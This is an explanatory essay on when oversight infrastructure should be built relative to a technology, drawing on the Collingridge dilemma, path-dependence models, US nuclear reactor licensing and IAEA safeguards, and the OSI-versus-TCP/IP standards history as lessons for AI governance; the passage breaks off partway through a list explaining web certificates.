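# Building oversight infrastructure before the capabilities it is meant to govern

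## Why the timing of oversight matters

Oversight infrastructure consists of the standards, tests, monitoring tools, registries and institutions that people use to inspect and govern a technology. It is separate from the substantive rules it supports. For example, a speed limit is a substantive rule, and the infrastructure for enforcing it includes number plates, a register of vehicle owners, radar guns and police officers who know how to use them. A council can lower the limit in an afternoon and enforce the new one straight away because the plates and register already exist, whereas replacing them would take years.

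Infrastructure also depends on more assumptions about the technology than the rule does. A speed limit of 50 applies to anything that moves on a road, but a plate-reading camera works only on vehicles with plates, so it misses electric scooters. People who build inspection equipment early therefore have to guess what the inspected thing will look like. If they wait, the technology may spread in a form that is hard to inspect, and they will have to retrofit oversight to something already in wide use. Governments and engineers have tried both approaches with reactors, computer networks and voting machines, and are now trying both with AI. People still disagree about whether early oversight changes which technical designs win, and how serious the consequences are when the early guess is wrong.

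### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, set out the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Avoiding harm from a technology takes knowledge of the harm and the power to change the technology, and the two rarely arrive together. Early on, engineers can redesign a technology cheaply, but nobody yet knows what it will do. By the time its effects are plain, changing it has become slow and expensive. This is the Collingridge dilemma. (His own answer was to favour decisions that stay easy to correct.)

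The spread of a technology both reveals its effects and makes it harder to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a review of some forty years of risk management, explains that the effects show up only after firms have built the technology into products and sold it widely, and people have arranged their lives around it. Over those same years, manufacturers, workers and customers gain a stake in keeping the technology as it is. The political theorist Langdon Winner, writing in the same year as Collingridge, argued that equipment, investment and habit make technologies hard to change. Leach (2026) quotes that passage in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* as a reason for studying early US Senate hearings on AI.

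Societies sometimes do control a technology in time, so the dilemma does not hold strictly. Industrial countries, for example, have cut air pollution and made flying very safe. One reason for such exceptions is that a new machine may cause harm in a way that is already understood. If it burns fuel, chemists know what its exhaust will contain before anyone buys one. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table." Another reason is that the power to control may be unusually strong, as in aviation, where competent operators run highly standardised machines and nobody opposes preventing crashes.

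The dilemma is most severe when the mechanism of harm is itself new, as when chemists discovered in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons, already in mass use, destroy stratospheric ozone. It also arises when the harm depends on how people choose to use a versatile tool, or when one name covers a loose collection of techniques, as the review says is true of artificial intelligence. The review also adds a caution about its own success stories, since a few decades without a catastrophe may be too short a period to show that the risk of a rare one is under control.

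### Path dependence and lock-in

Collingridge's explanation of why technologies become hard to change relies on people defending their interests. Economists found a mechanism, path dependence, that can work without anyone defending the technology. A process is path dependent when early choices or accidents influence which later choices are available or cheap. It ends in lock-in when a design persists because replacing it costs too much, even if a better one exists.

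The economic historian Paul David (1985) used the typewriter keyboard as his example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent about six years rearranging the keys of his machine to stop its typebars jamming, and mechanics at the Remington company finished the QWERTY layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival makers were selling typewriters that had no typebars to jam. Touch typing arrived late in the decade and used the Remington layout from the beginning. Between 1895 and 1905 the main rival makers began offering QWERTY too.

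David gives three causes for QWERTY's persistence: typists' skills have to match the keyboard, each new QWERTY typist makes a QWERTY machine more useful to the next employer, and typing skills are hard to unlearn. Manufacturers adapted to typists because converting a machine was cheaper than retraining a typist. Something similar may hold for oversight. Once inspectors have trained on one design and laboratories have built their tests around it, designers may find it cheaper to fit their systems to the existing training and tests.

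W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) turned stories of this kind into a model. Adopters arrive one at a time, in an unpredictable order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology improves with use, so every adoption makes it more valuable. At first both camps follow their preferences, and the lead drifts back and forth at random. Eventually a run of luck puts one technology so far ahead that its accumulated improvements outweigh the other camp's preference, and from then on everyone chooses it.

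Arthur showed that when two technologies compete and the returns to adopting each keep rising steadily, one is certain to take the whole market, but even an observer who knows every preference and payoff cannot predict which. If the improvements eventually run out, both may survive. A small tax or subsidy can shift the tipping point, but it has no effect once the market has tipped, and a large one then risks driving out the leader.

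### A worked example

Arthur's better-known 1989 article on the same subject has a simpler example with only one kind of adopter. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis reproduce it in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* to dispute it. In the example, Design A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it. Design B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten.

| People who have already adopted that design | Worth of A | Worth of B |
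|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first adopter chooses A because it offers 10 and B offers 4. After ten adopters, A offers 11 and B still offers 4, because B has had no users and so has not improved. No one ever adopts B, although any group of more than thirty adopters would have done better with it.

Suppose a regulator requires an inspection that lowers the value of A by 7 for each adopter. If the regulator imposes it at the start, A is worth 3 and B is worth 4, so the first adopter chooses B. B improves as more people adopt it, and after thirty adoptions it is worth 13. The regulator could then abolish the inspection and newcomers would still choose B, because A would be worth only 10. If the regulator instead imposes the inspection after 100 people have adopted A, the next adopter still chooses A, which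 is worth 13 even with the inspection, while B is worth 4. At that stage the inspection would have to lower A's value by more than 16 to change anyone's choice, compared with more than 6 at the start.

The same arithmetic can also favour the worse design. If the growth rates are swapped, so that A gains 3 for every ten adopters and B gains 1, the inspection still leads the first adopter to choose B. After 100 adoptions B is worth 14, whereas A would have been worth 40, or 33 to someone paying for the inspection. A regulator who sees the mistake can undo it by dropping the requirement, but only before B's sixtieth adopter, while B is still worth less than 10. After that, new adopters will keep choosing B even without the requirement.

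At the start, the regulator sees only the top row of the table, which is the same in both versions. The lower rows contain the knowledge that Collingridge thought would come too late.

### Is costly lock-in rare?

Liebowitz and Margolis think cases like the one in the first table are rare in real markets. They distinguish three claims that other writers conflate. An early choice may persist and do no harm. It may persist and turn out badly, though nobody could have known better when it was made. Or it may persist even though people knew, or could have found out, that a feasible alternative was worth the cost of switching. They count only the third as a market failure, and they argue that it requires unusual circumstances: somebody can see that B is better, ordinary adopters can see only the next payoff, and the person who can see B's advantage does not profit from it.

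The numbers show why they find that odd. An owner of B who knew the whole table could pay each of the first ten adopters a little over 6 and each of the next ten a little over 3. This would bring B level with A for about 90 in all, with most of B's growth still to come, and she could recover the money from later adopters. An owner of A could subsidise too, but he would lose a bidding war because B creates more total value over a hundred adopters (1,750 against 1,450, if each adopter keeps the payoff on offer when he arrived).

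Their historical example is the videocassette. Sony began selling the Betamax in 1975 and had the American market nearly to itself for almost two years. VHS machines arrived in the summer of 1977 with a four-hour tape and outsold Beta within months, so an early lead did not protect the design that buyers liked less. They also dispute the QWERTY story, including the claim that typists who retrained on a rival keyboard earned back the cost in ten days. David (1997) later replied in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that their three-way classification was of limited use to historians and misleading about policy.

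The sceptics have the stronger position on how often harmful lock-in happens. David himself wrote in 1985 that one story does not establish how much of the world works this way. But oversight can decide which design wins even without a market failure in the sceptics' sense. Collingridge's situation is the middle case, a reasonable decision on poor information that people later regret and cannot easily reverse. Liebowitz and Margolis do not call this inefficient, but a regulator still has to live with it. The person they expect to fix a bad standard is also harder to find among public rules. The owner of a video format can profit from making it the standard, but no one owns a safety test or profits from replacing it.

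### How oversight reaches a design

Regulators can do more than impose compliance costs. They can also require approval, which is blunter because a product they refuse cannot compete at all. Britain's Parliament went further still with the Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a commercial war over the distance between rails, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) recounts. Arthur lists the British gauge, which he calls excessively narrow, among the choices that later generations found hard to escape.

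The conditions an authority sets for approval can continue to shape designs after the authority drops them. For roughly two decades from the end of the 1970s, the United States treated encryption products as munitions and barred exports of strong ones. Engineers writing technical standards therefore included a weak "export-grade" option. The government dismantled most of the restrictions within a few years of a critical National Academies report in 1996, but the weak option stayed in the standards. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, links the practice to security holes that came to light as late as 2023 in a radio standard used by public safety organisations. This is a real example of the second version of the table, since the design remained after officials withdrew the restrictions that had favoured it.

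A government that procures a technology early supplies the first adoptions, which have the most influence in Arthur's model. The US government did this for the internet, as a funder and key early customer of implementations that private firms would have found risky. A government can also require products to pass a test before it buys them.

Tests influence design through what they can measure. A design standard specifies how something must be built, while a performance standard specifies the result it must achieve. Performance standards usually leave more room for new designs, provided somebody has a test that can measure the result on an unfamiliar design. Without such a test, a new design may be safe but nobody can prove it.

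The tools developers already have can also influence which designs they choose. In 2020, the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, regardless of whether it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks, for example, were an old idea that prospered once researchers could run them on graphics chips made for video games. Monitoring tools could have a similar effect. If mature inspection software exists for one design but not for its rival, a developer saves months of work by choosing the first, even where no law requires inspection.

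### What comparative histories have found

Historians who compare technologies have mostly sorted them by their properties and paid less attention to the order of events. In a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering by how dangerous each was, whether civilian and military uses overlapped, how hard it was for newcomers to enter, and whether there were physical things to control. He finds that governance succeeded where the people involved agreed on norms, officials could monitor something tangible, and government and industry cooperated. Nuclear inspectors could look for uranium and test explosions, and ten states have acquired the bomb, fewer than the 15 to 25 President Kennedy had feared by the 1970s. Export officials had only mathematics and software to track, and determined users got strong encryption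 anyway. Vermeer judges that none of the four is a perfect analogue for AI. Governance of AI systems that are dangerous, expensive and dependent on traceable hardware might borrow from the nuclear model, that of low-risk systems from the internet, and that of cheap but dangerous systems from genetic engineering.

He is cautious about timing. He cites the Collingridge dilemma in connection with the internet, and suggests that a different early design for the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, might have made censorship harder. But he declines to say whether stronger government control at the start would have been better or worse.

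His encryption case counts against the simple view that earlier oversight is safer. The US government had no commercial competition in encryption before the 1970s, but it still lost control of the technology. Nuclear oversight also began early, but it could track physical materials such as uranium, so comparing the two cases cannot separate the benefit of starting early from the benefit of having materials to track.

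The polygraph shows what can happen when oversight starts late. In 1921 John Larson, an American police officer and physiology student, tried his blood-pressure recorder on a theft case, and newspapers named it the lie detector. A year later, a judge refused to admit lie-detector results in the murder trial of James Frye, and the case led to a rule that scientific evidence must rest on methods that scientists generally accept. Employers faced no similar check. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that by 1983 Congress's technology assessors counted more than a million hiring tests a year outside the federal government, though they found limited evidence that the device was valid.

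The same essay contrasts the polygraph with fingerprinting, which acquired standards, trained expert witnesses and official reviews after high-profile mistakes. The contrast is suggestive but confounded, because fingerprints are also much better evidence than polygraph traces, and a technique that works is easier to standardise.

### Four questions for any case

To judge whether early oversight made a difference, and whether the difference was worth having, an investigator needs answers to four questions.

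1. What came first? The date of a law is a poor guide. What matters is whether inspectors, tests and approvals were working before most adopters had chosen, since a statute may precede the technology by years and the means of enforcing it may arrive after the market has tipped.
2. What did the oversight assume about the design? The assumption may be explicit, as in a list of permitted components, or it may sit in a test that only one kind of product can take.
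3. Would the winner have won anyway? By 1846 the narrower railway gauge already had most of Britain's track, so the Gauge Act may have done little more than ratify a result. Evidence can come from places that lacked the oversight, or from records of why buyers chose as they did.
4. What did revision cost, and who paid? The bill includes new equipment and retraining, and also the harm that people put up with while a bad rule stayed in force because changing it was too much trouble.

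The question about the winner is the hardest to answer because nobody can rerun history without the oversight, so answers will usually be judgements of likelihood.

Hand-picked cases, however many there are, also cannot give a rate of success. Vermeer chose his four cases mainly because influential people were already citing them as models for AI. That is a sensible reason to study them, but it does not make them a representative sample. Writers return to reactors, wiretaps and voting machines because something memorable happened with them. An inspection scheme that worked without incident on an unremarkable technology attracts few historians, and one that ended a promising design in its first year may leave nothing to study. Arthur expected the past to contain a "fossil record" of discarded technologies that might have matched or beaten the winners, given equal development. Because they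 did not get equal development, historians cannot tell from that record which of them would have.

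## Nuclear power: licensing and inspection before most reactors were built

Nuclear power has two separate systems of oversight, and both were operating before most of the world's reactors were built. National authorities license reactors to protect the people who live near them. International inspectors track uranium and plutonium so that a government cannot secretly turn a power programme into a bomb programme. American officials wrote their licensing rules around one type of reactor, while the international inspectors organised their work around materials, so nuclear power offers a test of both approaches.

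### Three ways to build a reactor

A reactor gets its heat by splitting atoms of uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Each split releases fast neutrons, and these split other atoms much more readily once they have slowed down. Most reactors therefore use a moderator to slow the neutrons, along with a coolant to carry away the heat.

| Type | Moderator | Coolant | Usual fuel | Early builders |
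|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water | Ordinary water | The same water | Enriched uranium | United States |
| Gas-cooled | Graphite | Carbon dioxide or helium | Natural uranium at first, enriched later | Britain, France |
| Heavy-water | Heavy water | Usually heavy water | Natural uranium | Canada |

Ordinary water absorbs some of the neutrons, so a light-water reactor needs fuel enriched in uranium-235 at a separate plant. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and absorbs far fewer neutrons. It lets a reactor run on natural uranium, but it is expensive to make. Gas-cooled reactors are bulky, but they can run hotter, and their graphite warms up slowly if the cooling fails.

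A light-water core generates a lot of power in a small space and operates under high pressure. If a large pipe breaks, the water flashes into steam, while radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel even after the chain reaction has stopped. Light-water plants have therefore relied on emergency cooling systems and a strong containment building.

### How light water got its lead

The first customer, the US Navy, wanted an engine for submarines, so compactness mattered most. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of the Navy's reactor programme, had one contractor develop a light-water reactor and another develop a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. The *Nautilus*, powered by a light-water reactor, went to sea in January 1955. The sodium-cooled *Seawolf* had leaks, and the Navy later replaced her reactor with a light-water one.

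In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran both the military and the civilian nuclear programmes, wanted a power station quickly and gave the job to Rickover. His team and the manufacturer Westinghouse adapted a reactor design intended for an aircraft carrier. The resulting plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, started up in December 1957. It was the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear plant, and its electricity cost far more than power from coal.

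The federal government subsidized nuclear power through research spending and a limit on liability. According to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), the AEC accounted for about a fifth of all federal research spending just after the war, and power reactors took around 40 per cent of the AEC's research budget on average. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also limited operators' liability for accidents. The study estimates that this protection was worth at least as much through 2005 as the AEC spent on civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972, though it calls the figure highly uncertain. The liability limit covered every design, and the AEC paid for research on several, so these subsidies better explain why the United States had a nuclear industry than which reactor it chose.

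Manufacturers then subsidised the next plants themselves. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, at a fixed price that looked competitive with coal. Westinghouse made similar offers. The two firms lost hundreds of millions of dollars on the dozen or so plants they sold on these terms, but buyers took the prices as a sign of what nuclear power would cost. In 1966 and 1967 American utilities ordered around fifty reactors, nearly all of them light-water. Liebowitz and Margolis expect a design's owner to subsidise early adopters in this way, in the hope of earning the money back from later ones.

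### Cowan's lock-in argument

The economist Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) turned this history into a standard example of lock-in. Cowan started from the theory that when technologies improve with use, as in Arthur's model of adoption, one of them will take the market, and it may not be the best. He argued that light water fits this theory because it dominated even though people considered it inferior to other designs. He attributed this largely to the Navy, whose early adoption and heavy development gave light water a long head start before a civilian market existed. By the time rival designs were ready to compete, utilities and manufacturers had too much experience with light water to start again with another design.

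The head start is well documented, but the evidence of inferiority is weaker, and the rivals' records lend it little support. Britain stayed with gas cooling, but its Dungeness B station, ordered in 1965, did not supply electricity until 1983. Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, the largest gas-cooled power reactor that any American utility ran, was shut down for repairs for much of its short life and closed in 1989. Canada's heavy-water reactors, however, ran well for decades.

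Cowan's defenders can fairly reply that a neglected design is bound to perform badly, because its engineers have had few plants to learn from. But nobody knows how gas-cooled reactors would have performed after a hundred had been built with the Navy's money. The case therefore shows that an early customer can determine which design wins, but not that the wrong design won.

### Did licensing choose the winner?

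Licensing came early. Congress let private firms own reactors in 1954 if they held a licence, and the Atomic Energy Commission issued its basic licensing regulation, Part 50, in 1956. At first the rules favoured no particular design, and officials judged each applicant's proposed safety principles case by case.

The AEC then began to write the principles down. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Proposed Amendment to 10 CFR 50*, its staff recommended criteria as guidance for applicants. The draft that the AEC published in July 1967 covered every type of nuclear plant. The final version, the Atomic Energy Commission's 1971 *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, set minimum requirements only for water-cooled plants "similar in design and location" to those that already had construction permits. In effect, the AEC used the plants it had already approved to define an acceptable one.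 For other plants, the criteria were only guidance.

Some of the 55 criteria suit any reactor. One requires precautions against fire, for example, and another requires the physics of the core to counteract a sudden rise in power. Others presuppose the equipment of a water-cooled plant, such as an emergency system that replaces lost cooling water, and the accident behind many of them is a complete break in the largest coolant pipe. A review in the NRC's files concluded that slightly more than half of the criteria could apply to other reactors and that the rest needed changing or replacing. (The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, took over licensing from the AEC in 1975.)

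These criteria came too late to explain the choice of light water. The Navy had chosen it some twenty years before 1971, by which time American utilities had already ordered most of a generation of light-water plants. France and Japan also adopted light water, although neither was subject to American licensing. France gave up its own gas-cooled design for it in 1969, and Japan bought one British gas-cooled station before turning to American reactors. Canada, which had no enrichment plant, kept to heavy water. Fuel supply, price and the experience of American manufacturers explain these choices better than any safety rule does.

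It is harder to say whether the criteria entrenched light water afterwards. They did not deter every buyer, since several American utilities ordered large gas-cooled reactors from General Atomic in the early 1970s, when the criteria were already in force. All those orders fell through within a few years, as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. From the end of the 1970s, American utilities ordered no new reactors of any kind for about three decades, so historians have few decisions from which to judge the criteria's effect.

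There is better evidence that licensing caused friction for other reactor designs. In July 1979, Helium Breeder Associates was still corresponding with the NRC about separate design criteria for its gas-cooled breeder, a reactor meant to produce more fuel than it uses. The company's letter, *Review of Gas-Cooled Fast Breeder Reactor (GCFR) General Design Criteria* (1979), refers to a preliminary safety document from February 1971 and was addressed to the acting head of the NRC's light-water reactor branch. Later developers had to request exemptions from requirements for equipment their designs did not have. *Part 53*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, calls the mismatch "a persistent source of delay, uncertainty, and regulatory friction." Licensing probably added to the advantage that procurement had given light-water reactors.

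The AEC also had a good reason to write the rules as it did. A performance standard for reactors would require calculating how likely an unfamiliar design is to release radiation. The standard method, probabilistic risk assessment, estimates the chance of each chain of failures and adds them up. The first full American study of this kind appeared only in 1975. In 1971 officials knew how to check a pump or a containment building, but did not yet know how to calculate the risk of a release.

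### Part 53: a rule for any reactor

The NRC was slow to use the new method to extend its rules beyond light-water reactors. It published a first notice about a technology-neutral approach in 2006, and in 2012 it told Congress that the detailed parts of its regulations were clearly written for the existing light-water fleet. In the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019, Congress directed the agency to write a framework that any type of reactor could use.

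The NRC (2026) issued the resulting regulation, Part 53, in March 2026, almost two years before the legal deadline. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* gives its effective date as 29 April. Part 53 is optional, so applicants may still use Part 50 or the combined licensing process in Part 52, which dates from 1989.

Under Part 53 a developer proposes design features and shows, usually with a risk assessment, that they meet safety objectives. The NRC's *Part 53* overview lists several older requirements that the new rule replaces:

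- Under the 1971 criteria, safety systems must still work after the failure of any single component, however unlikely or unimportant that failure may be. Part 53 drops this test in favour of an assessment of the whole plant.
- A developer may rely on several barriers that together hold back radioactive material, such as coatings on the fuel particles, where the old criteria call for an essentially leaktight containment.
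- Operators may do some work from a remote site, and a factory may load fuel into a reactor before shipping it.

This freedom means that inspectors give up a crude test they can apply with confidence for a more targeted one whose inputs they cannot fully check. A risk assessment for a familiar reactor draws on decades of records about which pumps and valves fail, but for a new design many of the numbers are estimates.

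In late 2026 Part 53 is in force, and the NRC is already changing it. In October the agency finalised an amendment that lets applicants for commercial licences use test data from military and Energy Department demonstration reactors (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). A much larger proposal, 553 pages long (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026), would revise Parts 50, 52 and 53 together. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* says the proposal would let applicants depart from the General Design Criteria without requesting an exemption. The Breakthrough Institute says the next test is whether developers choose to use Part 53.

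In November 2026 the NRC approved construction of four helium-cooled Xe-100 reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas under its older licensing rules. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) describes the permit as the first in the US for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly sixty years. The developers had applied in March 2025, a year before Part 53 existed. Rules written for water-cooled plants evidently never amounted to a ban on gas-cooled ones, and the sixty-year gap was partly due to a lack of customers.

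### Counting material instead of approving designs

The second system began in December 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to promote peaceful uses of the atom and guard against military ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. Its safeguards, meaning the inspections and records that verify peaceful use, at first covered only the plants and materials that governments had agreed to submit, so a country could run other plants that nobody checked. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had agreed to supply in 1956, before the IAEA existed.

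The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, closed much of this gap. Members without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes, and in 1971 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement for these comprehensive safeguards. The world then had fewer than a hundred working power reactors, compared with more than four hundred now.

Inspectors work much like auditors. An operator keeps accounts of its nuclear material and periodically measures what it has, and inspectors check both. The central sum is:

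material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

A fuel factory that starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg and ships 850 kg should have 450 kg left. If it measures only 447 kg, inspectors must judge whether measurement error and residue in the pipes could explain the missing 3 kg.

They also need to know how much material would matter. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 per cent uranium-235). The figures allow for losses during manufacture, but they are a disputed proxy for what a bomb requires. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and some weapons specialists have argued for years that a competent designer would need much less.

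Most reactors are relatively easy to check. Their fuel arrives in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count, and cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved them between visits. Plants that handle loose material are much harder to check. A large reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium, may handle 8,000 kg of plutonium in a year. If its measurements are accurate to 1 per cent, the annual balance has an error of about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants rely heavily on cameras, sensors and frequent interim checks because the annual balance alone could miss a theft.

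### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had a comprehensive agreement, and the IAEA regularly inspected the research reactors and enriched fuel that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers in Iraq, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of that work had taken place in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

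Iraq was trying to enrich uranium that it had never entered in the accounts, so even a perfect check of the declared fuel would have found nothing missing. The comprehensive agreements applied on paper to all of a country's material, but in practice inspectors went to agreed points in declared plants. West Germany, Japan and other countries with large nuclear industries had pressed for these limits when governments negotiated the model agreement, to keep inspections from disrupting commercial plants or exposing their secrets. The arrangement rested on a guess that a country seeking a bomb would divert material from its civilian plants, where inspectors were already counting it.

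The IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A country that adopts it must report its nuclear material and also related activities, including uranium mining, fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors may visit any building on a nuclear site, often at 24 hours' notice or less, and in some circumstances other locations too. They may also wipe surfaces for dust, because a few particles can reveal that someone has enriched uranium in a room, even after the equipment has gone. These powers let inspectors look for undeclared activities, which do not appear in a country's accounts of its nuclear material.

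### A rule tied to a design and a rule tied to a material

The IAEA's focus on material has suited new reactors better than the General Design Criteria have. Every nuclear bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, whatever kind of reactor a country builds, while not every reactor needs an emergency water pump to be safe.

Design still affects how hard a reactor is to inspect. Operators shut down and open a light-water reactor to refuel it, usually every one to two years, so inspectors know when to come. Canadian-type reactors refuel while running, so the IAEA had to install equipment that counts the fuel bundles automatically. A reactor like the Xe-100 would be harder still, since its fuel consists of about 220,000 balls that circulate through the core and look alike. Inspectors need new instruments for these designs, but the definition of what they are looking for can stay the same.

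The two systems give different answers to the four questions set out for any case:

1. What came first? A licensing office preceded the commercial market, but the criteria written for water-cooled plants followed the big wave of orders. Comprehensive safeguards preceded most of the world's power reactors, but not the research reactor that made the plutonium for India's test.
2. What did the oversight assume? The AEC assumed that future plants would resemble those it had already approved. The IAEA assumed that governments would declare the places where the material was.
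3. Would the winner have won anyway? Light water very probably would have, given the Navy's support and the fixed-price sales. Safeguards do not seem to have changed which reactor won. Their effect on the spread of weapons is uncertain, because American pressure also did much to end weapons work in countries such as South Korea and Taiwan.
4. What did revision cost, and who paid? American developers bore the cost of exemptions and delay for decades, and electricity customers may have lost some useful designs. For safeguards, the first cost was the years in which Iraq's programme went undetected, and the IAEA has since needed more inspectors, more laboratory work and wider access to private premises.

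It took 55 years to get from the General Design Criteria to Part 53, but only six from the discoveries in Iraq to the Additional Protocol. This is probably in part because the failure in Iraq was public and frightening, whereas there is no public outcry when a reactor goes unbuilt. The IAEA's protocol is harder to apply than an NRC rule, because each country decides for itself whether to accept it, while the NRC can change a rule for every American applicant at once. More than 140 countries have accepted the protocol, but Syria had not when Israel bombed a building in its eastern desert in 2007. The IAEA later judged that the building was very likely an undeclared reactor.

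## The internet: an official standard that lost, and security added afterwards

Governments also tried to settle the design of computer networks before most organisations had a network. In the late 1970s an international standards body began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete set of rules for connecting computers of any make, and by 1990 American federal agencies had to buy products that followed it. The internet's rules, known as TCP/IP, became the standard in practice instead. They were designed with almost no security, and engineers have been adding it ever since.

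OSI was mainly a standard for compatibility, not safety. But it came with official tests and a purchasing rule, so its history shows how far early preparation lets a government choose a technical design.

### A standard in seven layers

In the 1970s, computers from different manufacturers could rarely exchange data. *OSI*, by the historian Andrew Russell in IEEE Spectrum, describes how representatives of the British computer industry proposed a common standard to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 1977. They hoped to reduce the dominance of IBM and the telephone monopolies. The ISO committee's chairman, the American database expert Charles Bachman, divided the work of communication into seven layers, each relying on the one below it.

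| Layer | Job |
|---|---|
| 7. Application | Tasks such as email and file transfer |
| 6. Presentation | Agreeing how to encode the data |
| 5. Session | Opening, organising and closing a dialogue |
| 4. Transport | Getting a whole message from one computer to another |
| 3. Network | Finding a route across several networks |
| 2. Data link | Moving data across a single link |
| 1. Physical | Cables and signals |

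A protocol is the set of rules that two computers follow to do the work of one layer. Because the layers were separate, different committees could write different protocols, and a firm could replace its cables without rewriting its email program.

The committees struggled to agree. Computer engineers wanted each packet of data to travel independently, like a letter in the post, while telephone engineers wanted the network to set up a path first, as it does for a call. The committees settled the dispute by including both, which made OSI larger and more complicated. Each standard also had to pass through four stages of drafting, and hundreds of engineers attended the meetings. The seven-layer model became an international standard in 1984, but many of the protocols came later.

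TCP/IP came from a much smaller group. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the original design in 1974. The Internet Protocol (IP) puts a destination address on each packet and passes it from network to network. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the computers at either end, puts the packets in order and has any missing ones resent. Cerf had also sought an international agreement, but in 1975 the telephone engineers' standards body rejected his working group's proposal as too risky. He then joined Kahn at ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, where the two could direct a small community of contractors.

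### The mandate and why it failed

For most of the 1980s OSI looked like the safe choice. In 1985 the National Research Council advised the Defense Department, which had paid for TCP/IP, to move to OSI. In 1988 the Commerce Department adopted the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP), a list of OSI protocols for federal purchases. It became mandatory on 15 August 1990.

Under the mandate, an agency could buy OSI software and still run its network on TCP/IP. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), the second version of the rule, let agencies buy other network products alongside OSI "for the indefinite future", and agency heads could grant waivers. Testing organisations were still developing conformance tests for the newest protocols, so in the meantime purchasing officers had to make vendors substantiate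 their own claims.

TCP/IP already worked. In the early 1980s ARPA and another defence agency had paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems, including the University of California's version of Unix. Anyone could implement it for free, whereas manufacturers had to buy the OSI standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) credits TCP/IP's success partly to start-ups such as 3Com and Cisco, which sold equipment to large organisations that wanted to connect their computers immediately.

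TCP/IP also had more users. The network engineer Noel Chiappa (2013), replying on a mailing list to Russell's article, thought this head start mattered a great deal because people join a network to reach the others on it. Arthur's model is based on the same increasing returns to adoption.

The government had also imposed TCP/IP. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the older protocol on its own network, so contractors had to switch to stay connected. That order covered a few hundred computers, the software was ready, and ARPA could cut off anyone who refused. GOSIP covered the whole federal government when some of the products were not yet on the market, and no agency lost its connection by ignoring it.

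In September 1993 NIST set up a panel to reconsider the policy. Bradner's *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* (1994), a column by a member of the internet's standards body, explains that officials wanted to know why use of TCP/IP kept growing despite the mandate. The panel's final report, summarised in NIST's *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel* (1994), concluded that no single family of protocols met all the government's needs. Milo Medin, a panel member from NASA, told internet engineers that networks would converge through "market forces, not Government fiat". American organisations that commented on the draft favoured it by two to one, while comments from abroad opposed it by three to one. The government dropped the requirement in May 1995, as NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) records.

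### What TCP/IP left out

Data on the early internet travelled as readable text, and nothing in the protocols confirmed that a packet came from the address written on it. Anyone who controlled a machine along the route could read or alter the traffic. This mattered little while users were mostly researchers, but it mattered much more once people began to shop and bank online.

OSI would not obviously have done better on security. Security was an optional part of GOSIP, and NIST described that part as "a placeholder for future security specifications". Someone would have had to add security later whichever standard won.

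### Adding encryption to the web

In 1995 Netscape, which made the leading web browser, released a protocol for encrypting web traffic. It runs on top of TCP, so website owners could adopt it without anyone changing the network underneath. Addresses that use it begin with "https".

Encryption alone does not protect a visitor, because an impostor can encrypt too. The browser also needs evidence that it has reached the right site, and certificates supply it:

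1. The site's owner creates two linked keys, a private one to keep secret and a public one to share.
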